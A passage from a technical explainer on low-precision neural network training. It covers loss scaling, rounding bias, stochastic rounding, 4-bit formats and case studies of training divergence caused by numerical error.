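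1. Run the forward pass and multiply the loss by $S$.
2. Run the backward pass in FP16, where every gradient is now $S$ times its usual size.
3. Convert the weight gradients to FP32 and divide them by $S$. In FP16 the division would push the small ones back to zero.
4. Update the weights as usual.

In the example above, a factor of 65,536 brings the gradient back to 0.001.

The harm from rounding small gradients to zero varies by network. Narang and colleagues trained six image classifiers in FP16 without loss scaling and matched FP32 accuracy. An object detector, Multibox SSD, diverged without scaling, but scaling by a factor of only 8 gave it a score of 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32. Gradients below 2⁻²⁷, which are still too small for FP16 after scaling by 8, must therefore have been irrelevant to training that network. A language model trained without scaling matched the FP32 run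 for 300,000 iterations before it went wrong, and a scaling factor of 128 fixed the problem.

The factor has an upper limit too, since $S$ times the largest gradient must stay below FP16's maximum of 65,504. A single factor for the whole network may not suit every layer. In the textbook's demonstration, a factor of 65,536 kept most of the first-layer gradients from rounding to zero, but more than a third were still zero.

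Modern software adjusts the factor as training proceeds. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, $S$ might start at 32,768. If any gradient comes out as infinity or "not a number", the software skips that update and lowers $S$. After a set number of steps without an overflow, it raises $S$ again. Narang and colleagues had suggested this *dynamic loss scaling* only as future work. Qi and colleagues point out its main inconvenience in large runs, which is that all the chips have to exchange data before every update to detect whether any of them had an overflow.

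BF16 made loss scaling unnecessary because it has the same range as FP32. However, it has three fewer mantissa bits than FP16, which makes the next kind of information loss worse. Underflow returns in 8-bit and 4-bit formats, but the existing per-tensor or per-block scales do much the same job as the loss-scaling factor $S$, with a separate factor for each group of values.

### Updates too small for the weight

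A gradient can survive the whole backward pass and still have no effect, because the update is tiny compared with the weight. The spacing between BF16 values near a weight $w$ is

$$u(w) = 2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, where adjacent BF16 values are 2⁻¹³, or about 0.00012, apart. Rounding to the nearest value discards any change smaller than half that spacing, or about 0.000061. An update of 0.000001 is 61 times too small, so a weight stored only in BF16 would not change even after a million such updates.

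FP32 master weights have a spacing of about 0.0000000019 near 0.02, so they record each update to within 0.1%. The BF16 working copy stays the same for about 61 updates in one direction, then jumps by 0.00012 when the master weight passes the halfway point to the next BF16 value. The next jump comes 122 updates later. The multiplications still use the BF16 weight, but the updates accumulate in the master weight between jumps. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026) calls the range of lost changes a dead zone and studies its effect when a separate program generates text from the BF16 copy during reinforcement learning.

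The learning rate determines how often rounding erases updates, because Adam's update to a weight is usually no larger than the learning rate. NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-parameter NVFP4 model at a rate of 0.00045 for the first 80% of the run, then lowered it to 0.0000045. At the first rate, a full-sized update to a weight of 0.02 covers almost four BF16 spacings. At the final rate, it is about 14 times too small to change the weight. If a model had only BF16 weights, they would gradually stop changing during the part of training meant for fine adjustments. This fits the advice in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that BF16 weights alone often suffice for short supervised fine-tuning at a high learning rate, while long runs with small updates need FP32.

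FP16 has more mantissa bits, but it absorbs updates too. According to Narang and colleagues, an FP16 weight can lose an update when the weight is at least 2,048 times larger than the update. They tested this on a Mandarin speech recognition model trained on about 800 hours of recordings. The model matched ordinary FP32 training when it kept an FP32 master copy of the weights, but its accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms with FP16 weights alone. Absorption may not explain the whole loss, since about 5% of the model's weight gradients were below 2⁻²⁴ and could have underflowed.

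Some of the optimizer's numbers can be stored in lower precision than others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run that kept Adam's two running averages in BF16 without visible harm, but kept the master weights in FP32. The averages probably tolerate BF16 because they change by larger steps, relative to their size, than the weights do. With a common setting, each new squared gradient has a 5% weight in its running average, while BF16 loses only changes below about 0.4%.

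### Long sums

A weight gradient is computed as a matrix product, and each of its entries is a sum with one term for every token. When the running total has too few bits, rounding discards part of each new term. Narang and colleagues found that some FP16 models fell short of FP32 accuracy unless the hardware added up the products in FP32. NVIDIA's Volta chips, introduced in 2017, could do this.

Errors in long sums became a problem again with 8-bit training. DeepSeek used NVIDIA's H800, a variant of the H100. In FP8, the chip's matrix circuits align 32 products by their largest exponent, keep about 14 bits of each and cut off the rest. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the running total has 13 mantissa bits, compared with 23 in FP32. Once a total contains 4,096 similar positive terms, the next term is only two to four times the smallest step the total can take, so cutting off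 the extra bits can remove almost a third of that term. In DeepSeek's test on random matrices with sums of that length, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

DeepSeek worked around this in software by moving the partial sum to the chip's general-purpose circuits after every 128 products and adding it to an FP32 total. A sum of 4,096 products thus became 32 sums, each too short to lose much precision. The software multiplied by the block scales in the same step, since each scale also covered 128 values. One group of threads could keep the matrix circuits busy while another moved its results, so the extra work added little time.

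The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calls this a compromise and recommends that chipmakers support more precise accumulation. Intel's Gaudi avoids the limitation by always accumulating in FP32, according to *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025). NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips also produce FP32 sums and apply block scales in hardware.

Large runs also add up gradients outside the matrix circuits. A chip often processes its share of a batch in several pieces, adding each piece's gradient to a running total, and then all the chips combine their totals. In BF16, a total of equal gradients would stop growing after 256 additions, just as a total of ones does. DeepSeek and NVIDIA therefore keep these totals in FP32. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* uses BF16 for another kind of sum, in which several chips each compute part of one layer's output. Such a sum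 has only one term per chip, so less can be lost to absorption.

### Why bias is worse than noise

Even with well-chosen scaling factors and sums kept in higher precision, rounding the inputs to each multiplication adds an error to nearly every number. Whether these errors hurt training depends less on their size than on whether they tend to fall in the same direction.

Write the rounding error in the gradient from token $i$ as $e_i = b + n_i$. Here $b$ is the bias, the same for every token, and $n_i$ is random noise with an average of zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If the noise is independent from token to token, the average error over $N$ tokens has

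$$\text{mean} = b, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Increasing the batch size $N$ reduces the noise in the gradient but not the bias. Over $T$ steps, a bias of $b$ per step adds up to $Tb$, while the noise partly cancels and typically adds up to only $\sigma\sqrt{T/N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise for a single example.

If the noise is 0.4 per token and the bias is 0.01, the noise for one token is 40 times the bias. Averaging over a batch of 10,000 tokens reduces the noise to 0.004, which is less than the bias. After 1,000 steps, the accumulated bias is 10 and the accumulated noise is about 0.13.

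Bias also builds up from layer to layer. If rounding made the gradient 1% too small at each of 60 layers, the first layer would receive a gradient 45% too small. Independent errors of 1% in either direction would typically leave it off by about 8%, but the error would differ for each token, so the batch average would be much closer. Adam can correct for a gradient that is too small everywhere, because it divides by the gradient's recent size. It can't correct a bias that differs between weights, which turns the update in a wrong direction at every step. *Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026) gives such persistently wrong directions as the intuitive reason for avoiding bias in gradients.

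Rounding to nearest introduces little bias when values are spread evenly between the points of a fine grid, because about as many round up as down. A 4-bit grid is too coarse for this to work reliably. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* lists three causes of bias: values that cluster on one side of the rounding thresholds, small values that all round to zero, and large values that are all clipped to the format's maximum.

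### Stochastic rounding

If 1,000 tokens each contribute a gradient of 0.2 after scaling, the true total is 200. In the 4-bit format E2M1, the nearest value to 0.2 is zero, so rounding each gradient to the nearest value gives a total of 0. *Stochastic rounding* turns each 0.2 into 0.5 with probability 0.4 and into 0 otherwise, which gives a total typically within 8 of 200.

Stochastic rounding rounds a number $x$ between neighbouring values $a$ and $a+u$ up with probability $(x-a)/u$ and down otherwise, so the average result is exactly $x$. If the neighbours are 3 and 4, the number 3.2 becomes 3 with probability 0.8 and 4 with probability 0.2, and the average is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2.

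The cost is a larger error each time. The variance is $u^2p(1-p)$, at most $u^2/4$. For 3.2 it is

$$0.8 \times (-0.2)^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$$

Rounding to nearest always gives 3, with a squared error of 0.04. Stochastic rounding of a single number has an expected squared error of 0.16, four times as large. But averaging $N$ independent stochastic results reduces the error variance to $0.16/N$, which is below 0.04 when $N$ is five or more. Averaging nearest-rounded copies doesn't reduce the error, because every copy is 3.

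In the same way, stochastic rounding can keep small updates from being absorbed. When a weight near 0.02 gets an update of 0.000001, it moves up by a whole BF16 spacing with a probability of about 0.8%, or once in 122 updates on average. The weight moves at the right rate overall, but in random jumps. Software can do this by adding a random 16-bit number to the last 16 bits of an FP32 number and then cutting those bits off, and Blackwell chips have instructions for stochastic rounding in conversions to 4-bit formats.

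Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues applied stochastic rounding to deep networks in *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015). They credit Höhfeld and Fahlman (1992) with randomly rounding weight updates earlier, in much smaller networks. Gupta and colleagues trained image classifiers with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their convolutional network failed to converge with rounding to nearest because most updates rounded to zero, the same problem that stops a BF16 weight from changing. With stochastic rounding, its test error was 0.83% with 14 of the 16 bits used for the fraction and 0.90% with 12, compared with 0.77% in 32-bit floating point. The networks were small by later standards.

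The extra noise from stochastic rounding makes it a poor choice for the forward pass. An error there changes the network's output for the current token, and the loss depends on that output before any averaging over the batch. NVIDIA's 4-bit recipe therefore uses stochastic rounding only for gradients and rounds weights and activations to nearest.

Quantized training also becomes less effective when the gradient is too small relative to the quantization noise, even if the rounding is unbiased. *FP4 All the Way*, a 2025 paper on 4-bit training, puts the threshold at the point where the length of the full gradient vector falls below about $\sqrt{3}$ times the quantization noise.

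### Error feedback

There is a way to avoid bias without random numbers: store each rounding error and add it to the next number before rounding. In *error feedback*, a value $\theta_t$ at step $t$ becomes

$$q_t = \text{round}(\theta_t + r_{t-1}), \qquad r_t = \theta_t + r_{t-1} - q_t$$

where $r$ is the leftover error. Applied to 3.2 five times in a row, this gives 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3, whose average is exactly 3.2. The leftovers along the way are 0.2, 0.4, −0.4, −0.2 and 0.

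At each step $q_t - \theta_t = r_{t-1} - r_t$, so when the errors are added up, every leftover except the first and the last cancels. No leftover exceeds half a spacing, so the accumulated error never exceeds one spacing, however many steps are taken. With stochastic rounding, the accumulated error averages zero but tends to grow in magnitude with the number of steps.

Error feedback takes memory because it stores each rounding error and adds it back at the next step. Gao and Gao report 6.9 GB of stored errors for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, with one FP32 number per weight. The method also needs a value that persists from one step to the next, as a weight does. A layer's gradient from a single token appears only once, so there is no later gradient to which its error would naturally be added. This probably explains why 4-bit recipes use stochastic rounding for those gradients.

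### Spreading outliers before rounding

The noise in stochastic rounding depends on the spacing of the grid, and in a block with a shared scale the largest value sets that spacing. One outlier therefore makes the rounding of all its neighbours noisier. A *Hadamard transform* spreads the outlier over the whole group before rounding. It multiplies a group of $d$ numbers by a matrix $H$ whose entries are all $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, arranged so that $HH^{\top}$ is the identity. For four numbers, the matrix is

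$$H = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

It turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which halves the largest value. With 16 numbers, a lone outlier would shrink to a quarter of its size.

The transform leaves the matrix product unchanged as long as the software applies it to both inputs. For example, multiplying (8, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 4) entry by entry and adding the results gives 8. The transform turns these vectors into (4, 4, 4, 4) and (5, −1, −2, 0), and their product is 20 − 4 − 8 + 0, which is also 8. The software therefore doesn't need to undo the transform afterwards. Rounding happens between the transform and the multiplication, so only the rounding errors differ.

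The same matrix can create an outlier, because it turns (4, 4, 4, 4) back into (8, 0, 0, 0). The *random* Hadamard transform guards against this by first flipping the signs of randomly chosen entries. If it flips only the third, the vector becomes (4, 4, −4, 4), which the matrix turns into (4, −4, 4, 4), with no outlier.

*Training LLMs with MXFP4* (2025) combines random Hadamard transforms with stochastic rounding to get unbiased gradients with less variance. When NVIDIA tried the transform on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, however, it lowered the loss when applied to the multiplication that produces weight gradients but raised it when applied to the other two. The company's engineers suspect that the transform adds some rounding error, which can outweigh the benefit of removing outliers. In the 12-billion-parameter model, transform groups of 4 gave a higher loss than groups of 16, while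 groups of 128 were only slightly better than groups of 16.

### MS-EDEN

Stochastic rounding removes bias by making each 4-bit value noisier. Panferov and colleagues developed a method, MS-EDEN, that moves the randomness elsewhere. It adapts EDEN, a technique for compressing the data that computers exchange when they train a model together. MS-EDEN works in four steps:

1. Apply a random Hadamard transform to groups of 128 numbers.
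2. Round the results to NVFP4 in the ordinary way, to the nearest value.
3. For each block of 16, compute a correction factor $S$ from the transformed numbers $x$ and their rounded versions $q$.
4. Multiply the block's 8-bit scale by $S$, and round that scale stochastically.

The correction factor is

$$S = \frac{x \cdot x}{x \cdot q}$$

where the dots stand for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. It follows that $Sq \cdot x = x \cdot x$, which means that the corrected block has exactly the right length in the direction of $x$. Any remaining error is at right angles to $x$. The random transform makes that error point a different way each time, so it averages out.

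The last step is necessary because the corrections are small, usually between 0.94 and 1.06, and neighbouring E4M3 scales are at least 6% apart. If the scale is 1 and the correction is 1.03, rounding to nearest always returns 1 and loses the correction, because the next scale up is 1.125. Stochastic rounding picks 1.125 with probability 0.24 and 1 otherwise, so the average is 1.03.

Panferov and colleagues measured the squared error of several methods on normally distributed numbers in NVFP4:

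| Method | Mean squared error (× 10⁻³) | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 9.0 | no |
| Stochastic rounding | 23.5 | yes |
| Stochastic rounding, better of two scales | 17.5 | no |
| MS-EDEN | 9.4 | yes |

MS-EDEN has barely more error than rounding to nearest and less than half the error of stochastic rounding. The third row uses the two-scale method of Cook and colleagues. Rounding with either scale alone is unbiased, but choosing between the scales after seeing the random results reintroduces bias.

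One drawback is that the transform has to run along the direction of the sum, which differs between the forward and backward passes. The software must therefore round the weights again for the backward pass, and the 16-by-16 weight blocks that NVIDIA uses to avoid this no longer help. Panferov and colleagues found that MS-EDEN with the second rounding still gave a lower loss than stochastic rounding without it.

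The benefit of the lower variance is less clear in larger models. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of rounding in the backward pass of a 30-billion-parameter model. Using MS-EDEN for every tensor was not clearly better than using it for gradients alone, which suggests that bias matters most in the gradients. When the last 15% of the layers stayed in BF16, all four methods gave indistinguishable results, including one that used the better-of-two-scales method throughout and no MS-EDEN.

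## Why do some low-precision training runs diverge?

A training run *diverges* when its loss starts to rise and does not come back down. In a *loss spike*, the loss jumps but often recovers. Both can happen at any precision, for instance when the learning rate is too high, so a rising loss in a 4-bit run does not prove that rounding is the cause. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a run that diverged twice, once because of precision and once for reasons NVIDIA's engineers could not determine.

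### Two divergences in one run

NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. The model had two extra blocks that predicted tokens beyond the next one, which speeds up text generation after training. Each block's loss had a weight of only 0.05, and both blocks shared the main model's output layer.

In one run that used 4-bit multiplications, the training loss and the size of the weight gradients rose together after about 8 trillion tokens. To exchange gradients faster, the engineers had switched the running totals of the output layer's gradients from FP32 to BF16. Small additions to a BF16 total are easily lost to rounding, and NVIDIA concluded that the extra blocks' contribution was essentially lost. The second block's loss had started to spike before the main loss rose. The engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored the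 FP32 totals, and training became stable again while still using 4-bit multiplications.

The run diverged again at around 16 trillion tokens. This time the engineers switched every tensor to BF16, but the loss rose in much the same way. Going back to 15 trillion tokens and lowering the learning rate from there helped, so NVIDIA cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens. The engineers also noticed that the busiest expert's load in the first expert layer had grown from 4.8 times the average to about 12 times. Activations in the early layers had begun to grow at 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked at around 11 trillion. NVIDIA does not claim that either change caused the divergence.

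### Biased rounding in FlashAttention

In attention, every token has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The scores $S = \alpha QK^{\top}$ compare each token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. Softmax turns each row of scores into probabilities $P$, and the output $O = PV$ is an average of the values weighted by those probabilities. FlashAttention is a widely used program that computes all this in tiles, so it never stores the full table of scores.

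For more than two years, users reported that GPT-2 models trained with FlashAttention in BF16 ran normally for several thousand steps before the loss exploded. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) replayed the same batches in the same order and changed one thing at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No tiling | Loss still explodes |
| FlashAttention in the second layer only | Loss still explodes |
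| Standard attention in the second layer only | Stable |
| Attention output $O$ computed in FP32 | Stable |
| $O$ in FP32 for six of the 12 attention heads | Stable |
| Only the product of unnormalized probabilities and values in FP32 | Stable |

The rounding error in $O$ matters because the backward pass reuses $O$. To compute the gradient of the scores, FlashAttention needs one number per token, $\delta = \sum_i \partial O_i\, O_i$, which it calculates using the $O$ that the forward pass saved.

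That copy was too negative on average. Softmax subtracts the largest score in a row before taking exponentials, so the largest exponential is exactly 1. If several scores tie for largest, several values enter the sum at full weight, and in the troublesome features nearly all of these values were negative. Adding two BF16 numbers with the same exponent and sign gives either a BF16 value or a number exactly halfway between two. In one example from the paper, the main terms add up to −4.703125, halfway between −4.6875 and −4.71875. The usual rule for ties would pick −4.6875, but smaller negative terms bring the sum to −4.70399, just past halfway, so it rounds to −4.71875. When the main terms add up to a BF16 value, rounding removes only the small terms, which gives a much smaller error in the other direction.

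The gradient $\partial O$ tended to be negative in the same features, so $\delta$ came out too large. If $e_T$ is the error in $\delta$ for token $T$, the resulting error in the gradient of the query weights has the form

$$\alpha \sum_T e_T\,(PK)_T^{\top} X_T \;\approx\; \alpha \Big(\sum_T e_T\Big) R$$

where $X_T$ is the layer's input for that token. Each term on the left is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. If these matrices varied a lot between tokens, their errors would largely cancel. Qiu and Yao found that they were similar across tokens and training steps, so a single matrix $R$ can stand for all of them. Since the $e_T$ were mostly positive, the error pushed the weights the same way at every step, until the weights and activations grew large enough to make the loss explode.

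The fix changes only the constant that softmax subtracts from a row of scores when scores tie. In exact arithmetic, the choice of constant does not affect the result. If the largest score is positive, the modified program subtracts a multiple of it, such as twice its value. If the largest score is negative, the program subtracts zero. No exponential then equals exactly 1, and the bias disappears. With this change, a small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion.

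Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, tested more directly whether the size of the error or its direction matters. At every training step, they recomputed the rounding error in the attention output and injected it into the backward pass, in some runs after altering it:

- Unchanged, it made all five runs collapse.
- At half the size, it still made all three runs collapse.
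- At full size but with randomly scrambled signs, it made none of four collapse.
- Random noise of the same size made neither of two collapse.

Errors from other parts of the network can cause the same failure. When Xie and colleagues rounded the attention values or the feed-forward layers' weight gradients to a 4-bit grid, the query weights grew out of control and all four runs collapsed. None of the four runs with *query-key normalization*, which rescales queries and keys to a standard size, collapsed.

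They also found that their reproduction, which is based on Qiu and Yao's public code, keeps its running totals in BF16, whereas chipmakers' versions use FP32. One run with FP32 totals was still stable after 103,400 steps. The chipmakers' versions didn't collapse either, but those tests lasted only 4,900 steps, and the failure that Qiu and Yao analysed came after more than 6,600 steps.

### A wrong gradient in FlashAttention-3

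Chen, Dong and colleagues (*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, 2026) found a related failure in FlashAttention-3 itself. They trained a model with 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. Training looked healthy for the first 25 billion tokens, but then the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) grew a thousandfold. The final loss was 0.2 higher than with FP32 attention, although no value became infinite or undefined.

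To find the cause, researchers froze the model after 33.6 billion training tokens and recomputed the backward pass of attention in FP32 for two of its 24 layers. The forward pass stayed bit-for-bit identical, but the gradient norm fell more than a hundredfold, which means almost all of the original gradient was numerical error.

Part of the error came from a known shortcut in the softmax code, which merges two operations and rounds only once. Removing it stopped the blow-up, but the typical error in the query gradients was still 219% of their true size.

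The remaining error violates a property of exact attention. Adding the same vector to every key leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the query gradient must not depend on a vector shared by all keys. Exact attention satisfies this because the score gradients in each row sum to zero. Suppose a row of score gradients is 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0, and the first coordinate of all four keys is 65,536. The four contributions to the first coordinate of the query gradient then cancel exactly. In BF16, however, 1.0029 rounds to 1, so the row sums to −0.0029. With $\alpha = 1/8$, that coordinate of the query gradient is about −24 instead of 0.

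The error grows with the keys, and Chen and colleagues found that it also drives up the attention scores. Their fix, GProj, sums each row after rounding and subtracts that sum from the row's entries in proportion to the attention probabilities. This cuts the query gradient error to 0.34% and adds 4.7% to the time per training step. The run with only the softmax repair looked stable to the end, even though its gradients were badly wrong.

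### SwiGLU outliers late in FP8 training

Some failures take hundreds of billions of tokens to develop, so short tests miss them. Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in FP8. Training diverged after roughly 200 billion tokens, twice as many as earlier FP8 experiments had used.

They traced the divergence to SwiGLU, a common type of neuron that multiplies two functions of its input $x$:

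$$\text{SwiGLU}(x) = (x \cdot w_1)\,(x \cdot w_2)\,\sigma(x \cdot w_2)$$

The factor $\sigma$ is close to 1 when $x \cdot w_2$ is large, so if the weight vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ are equal, the output grows with the square of the input. If $x \cdot w_1$ and $x \cdot w_2$ are both 10, the output is about 100, and doubling the input raises it to about 400. The paper proves that, in neurons with large inputs, the usual penalty on large weights eventually makes $w_1$ and $w_2$ equal or opposite. In the failing run, their correlation in one channel rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion tokens.

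The resulting outliers were especially harmful because the software used *delayed scaling*, which sets the FP8 scale from the values of earlier steps. A sudden outlier could therefore exceed the format's range. When Fishman and colleagues left only SwiGLU's output in BF16, the model trained normally, so the other components were not causing the divergence. Their Smooth-SwiGLU method keeps this output in FP8 but gives each channel its own scale. After training, the scales can be merged into the weights, so they add no computation at inference.

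*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) reports that gated units in general, not just SwiGLU, amplify outliers, as do normalization layers placed before each block. Runs can also fail late without delayed scaling. *Apertus* (2025) describes switching an 8-billion-parameter model to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, with scales computed from the current values. Throughput rose by 26%, and the loss rose by only about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens, the loss rose much further, and the team returned to the earlier format.

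### Layer-norm weights in microscaling formats

In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) found that training often diverged even when each small group of values had its own fitted scale, which should prevent overflow. They trained nearly a thousand language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters in BF16 and in 6-bit and 8-bit microscaling (MX) formats, where 32 values share a power-of-two scale. All the BF16 runs converged, but some of the larger and longer MX runs diverged and never recovered. The loss jumped suddenly, usually after the gradient norm had been growing for some time.

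To look for the cause, they trained a small network twice from the same starting weights on the same data, once in FP32 and once in an MX format. They compared the gradients at each step and found that the error in the MX gradient first shrank relative to the FP32 gradient and then grew. Training tended to diverge when the error was about twice as large as the FP32 gradient. By then, the MX gradient pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the FP32 one.

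One source of the error was layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations and then multiplies them by learned weights. These weights tend to have similar values. For a block containing 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904, the standard's minimum rule for E4M3 gives a scale of 1/512, which turns these values into numbers between 452 and 463. The largest E4M3 value is 448, so all five become 448, or 0.875 after scaling back. This makes every weight too small and removes the differences between them.

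Clamping only partly explains the divergence. Doubling the scale would prevent clamping in this example, but when Su and colleagues doubled the scales in a run that was heading for divergence, the run still diverged. Leaving the layer-norm weights unquantized only delayed the divergence. The paper suggests that rounding the activations caused the rest of the problem.

Quantizing only the forward pass kept the language models stable in 8-bit formats, as did keeping activations and layer-norm weights in BF16. With E4M3 weights and BF16 activations, models of up to 540 million parameters reached a loss within 0.002 of full BF16 training. But fast 8-bit multiplication needs both inputs in 8 bits, so this combination loses much of the speed that is the reason for using an 8-bit format.

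### Attention probabilities in MXFP4

Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, tested 4-bit attention in a Llama-style model with 8 billion parameters. Four runs combined two choices of number format. The layers that produce queries, keys and values and process the attention output used either FP8 or NVFP4, while the attention probabilities and values used either FP8 or MXFP4. All four runs used the same backward pass.

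The runs had similar losses for the first 79 million tokens. At 131 million, both runs with MXFP4 probabilities and values had a loss of 7.97, compared with 5.41 for the two with FP8. At 55.5 billion tokens, the average losses were 8.94 and 8.18 with MXFP4 and about 2.5 with FP8. Gradient norms in the MXFP4 runs repeatedly reached the millions. Two later runs with MXFP4 and a larger batch also failed.

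Softmax probabilities are hard to represent in a 4-bit format because a few are large and many are tiny. In a separate test on random data, Hu found that MXFP4 rounded to zero probabilities that together made up about 4% of the total. But NVFP4 with an extra correction still lost 3%, and Hu did not train a model with it, so the test does not establish that the lost probabilities caused the divergence. The training experiment had only one run per combination and did not separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the values. A full training step took almost exactly as long with FP8, so the coarser format offered little benefit.

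### Absorption in the loss computation

Even FP32 can cause loss spikes. Networks trained for a very long time without a penalty on large weights sometimes show a repeating pattern called the *slingshot*, in which the last layer's weights grow quickly and the loss then jumps. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traced this pattern to how software computes the loss.

A classifier gives each class a score $z_k$, called a logit. The loss depends on

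$$Z = z_m + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq m} e^{z_k - z_m}\Big)$$

where $z_m$ is the largest logit. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 17. The exponential is then about 0.00000004, and FP32 absorbs it when adding it to 1. The gradient for the correct class, which should be −0.00000004, becomes exactly zero, while the gradient for the wrong class remains 0.00000004. The gradients across classes should add up to zero, and now they do not.

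The imbalance is tiny but always has the same sign. It pushes the average of the classifier's weight vectors away from the average of the features (the last layer's inputs). This pushes the features the other way, so both averages grow exponentially. Eventually some example's lead falls below the threshold and its gradient reappears. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Because they have been almost zero, the next update is about 40 times larger than usual and ruins the predictions.

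Computing only the loss in 64-bit floating point removed the spikes. Subtracting the average from the gradients, so that they sum to zero again, also removed them. Spikes are less likely to be visible in batch training because some examples still produce normal gradients.

In a 110-million-parameter language model, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero. But computing the loss in 64-bit precision made the logits grow faster, to an average of 498 after 100,000 steps, compared with 183 in FP32. Liu and colleagues attribute this to uneven word frequencies, which push the output weights in a common direction even without rounding.

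Rounding elsewhere in the output layer may matter more for language models. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) examines runs that diverge permanently after long, apparently healthy training. The rounding error in the output layer grew rapidly before each divergence. Lower precision made the runs diverge sooner, and higher precision made training more stable. Replacing AdamW in that layer with a simpler optimizer, SGD with momentum, slowed the growth of the logits and made long runs more stable.

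### How to tell a precision failure from an ordinary one

In most of these cases, the error was biased in one direction and built up while the loss still looked normal. A growing gradient norm can be an early sign of divergence, as it was in the microscaling runs, but it is not reliable. In Nemotron's divergences, the gradient norm rose at the same time as the loss, and before a slingshot spike the gradients are close to zero. Low precision can also cause problems quickly. The MXFP4 attention runs failed within about 0.1 billion tokens.

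Instability unrelated to low precision can look much the same. *K2-V2* (2025) attributes many loss spikes in language models to aggressive learning-rate schedules and to Adam's running averages, which lag behind changes in the gradients. Its developers flagged losses far above the recent median, let training continue through narrow spikes, and returned to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) showed that bad data alone can also cause divergence, by adding random tokens to clean training text.

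The most direct way to test whether rounding caused a divergence is to *branch* the run by restarting it from a saved checkpoint in two copies, one at the original precision and one at a higher precision, with the same data in the same order. If only the low-precision copy diverges, rounding is at least part of the cause. Engineers can then raise the precision of one component at a time, as Fishman and colleagues did with SwiGLU's output.

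If a low-precision run and a copy switched to higher precision both diverge, low precision may still be the cause, because the switch may have come too late. Su and colleagues trained a small network that was stable in FP32 but diverged in MXFP8 at about step 5,090. Switching to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the divergence. Switching at step 5,080 only delayed it, because errors from the earlier steps were already in the weights and the switch could not remove them.

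The cause of Nemotron's second divergence remains somewhat uncertain. The BF16 branch began at 16 trillion tokens, about when the divergence started. NVIDIA had also branched into BF16 at 5 and 10 trillion tokens, but each of those branches ran for only 74 billion tokens and ended long before the divergence. The tests show that the loss could rise at 16 trillion tokens without continued 4-bit rounding, but they don't rule out damage from rounding earlier in the run. A BF16 branch from 10 trillion tokens onward could have tested that, but it would have required training on another 6 trillion tokens.

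A check that takes less compute is to freeze the model and compute the gradient for the same batch at both precisions, as Chen and colleagues did. This can reveal a wrong gradient even while the loss looks normal, but not whether the error will eventually make the run diverge.

Sometimes low precision and ordinary training instability act together. When Su and colleagues varied the learning rate in their small networks, every format was stable at low rates. At a rate of 0.0005, two FP32 runs and six FP8 runs became unstable. At 0.001, some runs in every format became unstable, but the FP32 runs recovered faster.

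## How few bits can pretraining use?

Developers have pretrained models of more than 500 billion parameters with most of the multiplications in 4 bits. In the full-length comparisons published so far, the final loss of the 4-bit run is usually about 1% to 1.5% higher than that of an 8-bit or 16-bit run. Nearly all of these models keep some layers in 16 bits.

### From 16 bits to 8

Moving from 16 bits to 8 reduced accuracy very little. In their 2022 proposal for FP8, Micikevicius and colleagues trained language models of up to 175 billion parameters, with results close to those of 16-bit training. DeepSeek later used FP8 for the full training run of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, with fine-grained block scales to limit the harm from an outlier to one block. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss.

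*Quartet* (Castro, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) treats FP8 as lossless and uses it as the baseline for 4-bit training. Some other 4-bit studies also compare with FP8, so the gaps they report exclude any quality lost in moving from higher precision to FP8.

Training methods that work in 8 bits can fail in 4 bits. Jetfire, an 8-bit integer method, matches the accuracy of FP16 and trains about 40% faster. When Castro and colleagues adapted it to a 4-bit format, a model with 30 million parameters reached a loss of 7.03, compared with 3.50 for their own 4-bit method.

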